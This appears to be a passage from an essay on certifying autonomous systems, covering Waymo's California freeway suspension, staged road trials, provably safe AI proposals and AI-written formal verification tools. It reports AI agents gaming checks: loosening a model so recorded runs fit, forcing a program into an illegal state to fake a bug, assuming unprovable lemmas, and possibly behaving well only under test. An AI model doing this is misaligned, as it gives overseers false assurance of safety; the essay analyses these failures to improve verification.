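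The DMV found that Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed an "imminent hazard" to the public. On 11 November, the DMV restricted Waymo's permits for commercial service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

The order applied only in California, but Waymo stopped freeway driving everywhere. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, lists five affected areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Service on city streets continued. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026).

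Potter adds that this was the second time in 2026 that Waymo had halted freeway rides in California because of safety problems on highways. The first halt therefore did not settle whether the cars were ready for freeways. The Carscoops article *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* reports that Waymo also issued two safety recalls later in November, one of which had no fix by the end of the month. The timing alone does not show that the recalls and the freeway ban had the same cause.

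These incidents show that operation can expose a false assumption, in this case that the cars could recognise and obey temporary changes to a freeway. No published account connects the incidents with a formal proof, so they are not evidence that one failed. California's response resembles dynamic certification, because the DMV removed freeways from the approved contexts and left the others in place. It acted without waiting for an injury, but only after repeated incidents.

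The case also shows a gap in federal reporting. If there was no collision, NHTSA's order did not require Waymo to report the incidents, and they would not appear in any crash rate. Under the EU regulation, Waymo would have had a month to report them if the closed roads were outside its approved domain. If the roads were inside that domain, the deadline might depend on whether Waymo had to change its system to remove an unreasonable risk. A rule requiring companies to report every entry into a closed road would be clearer than either the order or the regulation.

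NHTSA is updating its guidance on automated driving, which will remain voluntary. GlobalAutoRegs lists work zones as a possible chapter, and the comment period runs until July 2027.

### Learning on public roads

Continued testing of driverless taxis puts road workers and pedestrians at risk, and unlike the passengers, they have not agreed to take part. They never agreed to share the road with drunk or distracted human drivers either, and delaying a safer car leaves more of those drivers on the road. At the rates Waymo reports, replacing human drivers with its cars would prevent about three injury crashes per million miles.

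In a 2017 RAND report, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared introducing self-driving cars when they are slightly safer than human drivers with waiting until they are nearly perfect. In most of the futures they modelled, waiting led to more deaths. Their argument is strong if regulators know that the cars are already safer, but this is usually in dispute when the cars are new.

A staged introduction can show whether a new car is safer than human drivers while limiting the harm if it isn't. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles, and the new car has either half that rate or twice it. In a trial of 5 million miles, the safer car would have about 10 injury crashes and the more dangerous one about 40, so the results would almost certainly show which it is. If the car is more dangerous, the trial would cause about 20 more injury crashes than human drivers would have had.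 Approving that car for a billion miles would cause 4,000 more, while refusing to try the safer car would lose the chance to prevent 2,000 over the same distance.

These figures support the trial, but it is still unfair to the people hurt in those 20 crashes. A regulator can reduce the unfairness by requiring compensation, telling the public what is happening and stopping the trial promptly. The calculation works only for failures common enough to show up in 5 million miles.

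The objection to finding faults on public roads is strongest when engineers could have found them elsewhere. A company can set up cones, a closed lane and a slow police car on a test track, so it should have good evidence of how its vehicles handle these situations before they drive among road workers. It may only be possible to discover hazards that nobody could reasonably have anticipated in traffic, and the case for allowing this depends on keeping the fleet small at first and restricting it quickly when a hazard appears.

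## Will AI that writes proofs change the answer?

Engineers have formally verified only small parts of autonomous systems, partly because experts needed months or years to write the models and proofs. AI can now do much of this work. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) anticipated this change in *Provably safe systems*, which makes the strongest case against the view that guarantees must be fallible. They argue that mathematical proof is the only way to be sure of controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses people at most kinds of thinking.

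### What a proof could enforce

Their argument starts from the fact that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. People therefore don't have to trust an AI that writes a program, as long as it also supplies a proof that the program meets its specification. A second program, simple enough for people to understand fully, checks the proof. A checker for the proof language Metamath can be written in 300 lines of Python. Tegmark and Omohundro want computers that won't run any program without a valid proof, and drones and DNA synthesisers that check a proof before they act.

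Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, because the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length. If each extra symbol doubles the number, there are about a trillion candidates 40 symbols long. If the prover can split the task into two independent halves of 20 symbols, each half has only about a million. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to become good at splitting proofs this way.

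They would leave the specification to people, with help from AI. They give an example they consider easy to write: nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. Even this needs care, because a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials.

Tegmark and Omohundro call proof the only path because of Gödel's completeness theorem. The theorem implies that if a property is true in every situation a set of axioms allows, it can be proved from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property can't be proved, there must be a way to violate it, which a malicious AGI may find.

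This is correct for a program with finitely many states and a complete description, because searching every state would either find a violation or prove that none exists. For a physical machine, the axioms may allow things that never happen. The drone's landing theorem failed when the model allowed an endless series of gusts, which no real drone meets. It is more dangerous when the axioms rule out things that can happen. In the stop-sign model, the car provably could not pass the sign, but on a wet road it would have.

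Tegmark and Omohundro recognise much of this difficulty in their list of open problems, which includes how far a real device can depart from its mathematical description, how to build sensors that attackers can't fool, and how to detect tampering with the hardware that checks the proofs. For sensors, they ask for "extremely high confidence" rather than certainty. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposed banning AGI that lacks provable, or at least quantitative, safety bounds.

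### World model, specification and verifier

Both men also contributed to a more cautious version of the proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which describes a family of methods that each have three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence, such as a proof or a limit on the probability of failure, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. David Dalrymple was then at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder whose Safeguarded AI programme pursued the same idea.

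Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | 7: everything that people might want, in every context |
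| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for inputs that make the system fail | 10: a sound limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They consider only the top three verifier levels strong. At level 8, the verifier can stop at any time and report how much it has left unchecked. At level 9, it gives a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, and that limit may be zero "relative to the world model".

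The machine-checked proof of safe following distance reaches at least level 9 on the verifier scale. Its specification is at about level 3 because it covers only collisions between two cars in one lane. Neither grade would change if the car's brakes were weaker than those in the model.

Dalrymple and colleagues do not claim infallibility. They write that any strategy for safe AI has to rely on beliefs about the real world, that these could be wrong, and that a world model makes them explicit. They also show how to include the doubt in the guarantee. Suppose that a proof covers *n* steps of operation and that, at each step, the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The real system then meets the specification with a probability of at least

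(1 − ε)^*n*

If ε is one in a million and the system takes ten steps a second, the guarantee is 99.9% for the first 100 seconds but only 37% for the first 28 hours. Raising the 28-hour guarantee to 99% requires an ε of about one in 100 million. The proof doesn't help estimate ε, so by the 3/*n* rule, engineers would need about 300 million independent steps without a mismatch to support that value, or nearly a year of operation by one machine.

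The proposal also includes continued testing, though not under that name. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring a deployed system for signs that its world model is inaccurate, and handing control to a trustworthy backup if any appear. They suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. They object to relying on tests alone, pointing out that specialists evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

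### Can anyone build the world model?

The main objection to both proposals is that the most worrying dangers involve things nobody can model accurately, such as human bodies and societies. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using an AI to verify, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an AI researcher, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proposals require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

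Dalrymple and colleagues also mention a narrower guarantee, a proof that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens. This is feasible if the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, because the proof is then mostly about a program that compares strings of letters. But the machine would still make a dangerous sequence that is missing from the list, and only biologists can work out which sequences belong on it.

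Dalrymple and colleagues reply to the general objection in three ways. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty. For example, it can allow for a range of human behaviour and require the verifier to check all of it. The following-distance proof does this by letting the lead car brake in any way up to a limit. But a range wide enough to cover everything can make the system too cautious to use, as Koopman and colleagues found for cars.

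A second, less convincing argument is that sufficiently accurate models must be possible because an AI that can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity must be able to predict the world well. But an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan and can correct mistakes along the way, while the verifier's model has to cover every plan the AI might choose. Accurate predictions inside a neural network also don't give people a model they can read and check.

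Their third reply is that the objection applies to every approach, because if nobody can model the world well enough to verify a property, presumably nobody can ensure it by other means either. Testers also make assumptions, but a test can expose a danger that nobody has modelled, as happened with the robot's tilting mounting.

An older objection, which *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, is that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories are accurate in the conditions where these systems work, and that the specification can require a system to stay within those conditions. This seems right, and a revision of physics is a remote worry for cars and drones. The larger problem, which they acknowledge in a footnote, is that even a perfect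 theory of physics does not supply the facts of a particular case. Whether a molecule is toxic depends on the state of human cells, and whether a car stops depends on the state of its tyres.

Finally, someone has to establish that the machine on site matches the one in the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro describe an attack in which a manufacturer's chip contains a hidden capacitor. A rare instruction gradually charges the capacitor until it gives the attacker access. A proof about the intended design would be correct but would not apply to this chip. Tegmark and Omohundro propose secure manufacturing, tamper detection and designs that are easier to inspect, all of which require people to examine physical objects.

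### How Specula checks a model against the code

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that AI could not yet verify programs without human help but probably soon would. Their forecast was good. AI agents have since written and verified both lean-zip and Philipp's security software. *FM-Agent* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) reports that proof generation has advanced so far that writing specifications is now one of the main obstacles to verifying large programs.

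AI can also write the formal models. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose AI agents read a program's code, documents and bug reports and write a model of it in TLA+, a language for describing systems in which many things happen at once. The agents also write invariants, which are statements that must be true in every state the program can reach. In earlier projects, the same researchers spent months writing such a specification by hand. Specula takes a median of 3.7 hours and $57 to check a system from start to finish.

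An AI can easily write a plausible model of a program that does not exist, so Specula makes three comparisons:

1. **From the code to the model.** The agents add recording instructions to the program and run it. A tool then checks that the model allows every recorded run.
2. **From the model to the invariants.** A model checker searches for states that the model allows but the invariants forbid.
3. **From the model back to the code.** If the search finds such a state, the agents try to make the real program reach it through the same sequence of events.

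The first comparison is not enough, because a model that allows everything will match any recording. The agents did cheat in this way. One was modelling a server that copies its log of events from a leader. To make a recorded run fit, the agent changed the model so that the server always overwrote the end of its log when a message arrived. The second comparison exposed the error: in the altered model, a delayed message could delete an entry that the servers had already agreed on. In the correct model, the server overwrites entries only if they conflict with the leader's.

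Specula found 249 bugs in 48 open-source systems, 207 of them previously unknown. Cheng and colleagues reported 89 to the developers, who had confirmed 68 and fixed 24 by the time of the paper. One was a deadlock in a library of the GCC compiler, where threads could wait for each other forever. It had been there for about five years and occurred only after a rare order of events that ordinary tests are unlikely to produce.

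The mistakes in the models are even more relevant to certification. The agents had to repair the model for all 48 systems and the invariants for 36 of them. Of the violations that reached the third comparison, 47.5% were real bugs, while 48.8% came from faults in the model or its invariants. Attempts to reproduce the violations in the running program exposed these faults, and the agents then corrected them.

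The comparisons also need a capable AI. On five of the systems, Specula found 62 bugs with Claude Opus 4.8 and only 10 with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6. In six cases, the weaker model "reproduced" a false bug by forcing the program into an illegal state, even though its instructions prohibited doing so.

Cheng and colleagues say that nothing formally guarantees that the model or the invariants are complete. Choosing invariants is especially difficult because it depends on what people want. A textbook rule for databases spread over several servers requires an entry to be on most servers' disks before the system reports it as saved. MongoDB, a widely used database, can be set to report an entry as saved when it is only in memory. Specula's agents learned from the project's history that the developers had chosen this for speed, so the agents used a weaker invariant. That was reasonable, but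 if the history made a mistake look deliberate, an agent could excuse it in the same way.

Ding and colleagues describe a specification that copied a mistake from the code. An AI-written C compiler rejected the valid keyword "nullptr" because a quick test of the first letter left out "n". When an AI wrote the specification from this function's own code, it included the faulty test, so the faulty function met its specification. Ding and colleagues derive specifications mainly from how the rest of the program uses each function, and found 522 new bugs this way in systems that developers had already tested. The method works if the rest of the program reflects the right intention, but it will not reveal a misunderstanding that runs through the whole program.

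### What becomes cheap and what does not

Specula can record the relevant state of a program and force a particular order of events by inserting pauses. Engineers working on cars and drones cannot replay a gust of wind or the exact wear on a tyre, and no code repository records how pedestrians will behave. Zheng and colleagues accept that AI can draft specifications and world models for such machines, but they insist that engineers check the drafts against observed behaviour and treat the AI as an assistant, not an authority.

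Better proofs can raise confidence only to the level of confidence in the assumptions. If an assessor is 80% sure of the assumptions and, independently, 95% sure of the proof, removing all doubt about the proof raises the chance that both are right from 76% to 80%. Any further increase requires evidence about the assumptions.

AI that writes proofs can make faulty formal models easier to detect, even though it cannot make the guarantee infallible. Engineers can use it to try proving the theorem again with one assumption removed at a time. If it still finds a proof, testers can ignore the removed assumption. Engineers can also repeat the proof whenever a measurement changes, and derive more runtime monitors from more detailed models.

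Testing is less informative when the system is an AI agent that may recognise a test. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such a system could behave well only when it detects features unique to the test environment. A clean test record may then be a poor guide to the agent's behaviour in use, so evaluators also need evidence from situations the agent does not take for tests.

### Weakening the specification until the proof passes

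When a proof fails, an organisation can correct the system or change what it is trying to prove. Sistany (2026) warns in *After Cheap Discovery* that a team close to a release date may weaken the specification until the proof passes. Weakening the specification is harder to notice than a decision to ship a known fault, because it looks like ordinary engineering judgement.

The car that keeps a gap of 38.8 metres shows how easy this would be. If its brakes deliver only 0.4 g, it needs a gap of 56.6 metres, so the proof fails. But if the engineers lower the assumed limit on the leader's braking from 0.7 g to 0.5 g, the required gap falls to 38.4 metres and the proof succeeds. The new theorem is correct, but the car can still hit a leader that brakes at 0.7 g.

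An AI agent could try hundreds of such changes in an afternoon. The agent that altered the server's log in Specula's model already did something similar, as did the one in Philipp's project that told the prover to assume what it could not prove. A proof checker will accept the proofs, because each weaker theorem is true.

Sistany recommends reviewing changes to a specification as carefully as changes to code, and starting to do so before the first deadline. For the car, a reviewer would need to ask what evidence the engineers had that vehicles ahead never brake harder than 0.5 g. Such a review will not catch a specification that was wrong from the start. Sistany gives the example of a program that trusts a component it should not. If the specification makes the same mistake, a prover will confirm that the program is correct.
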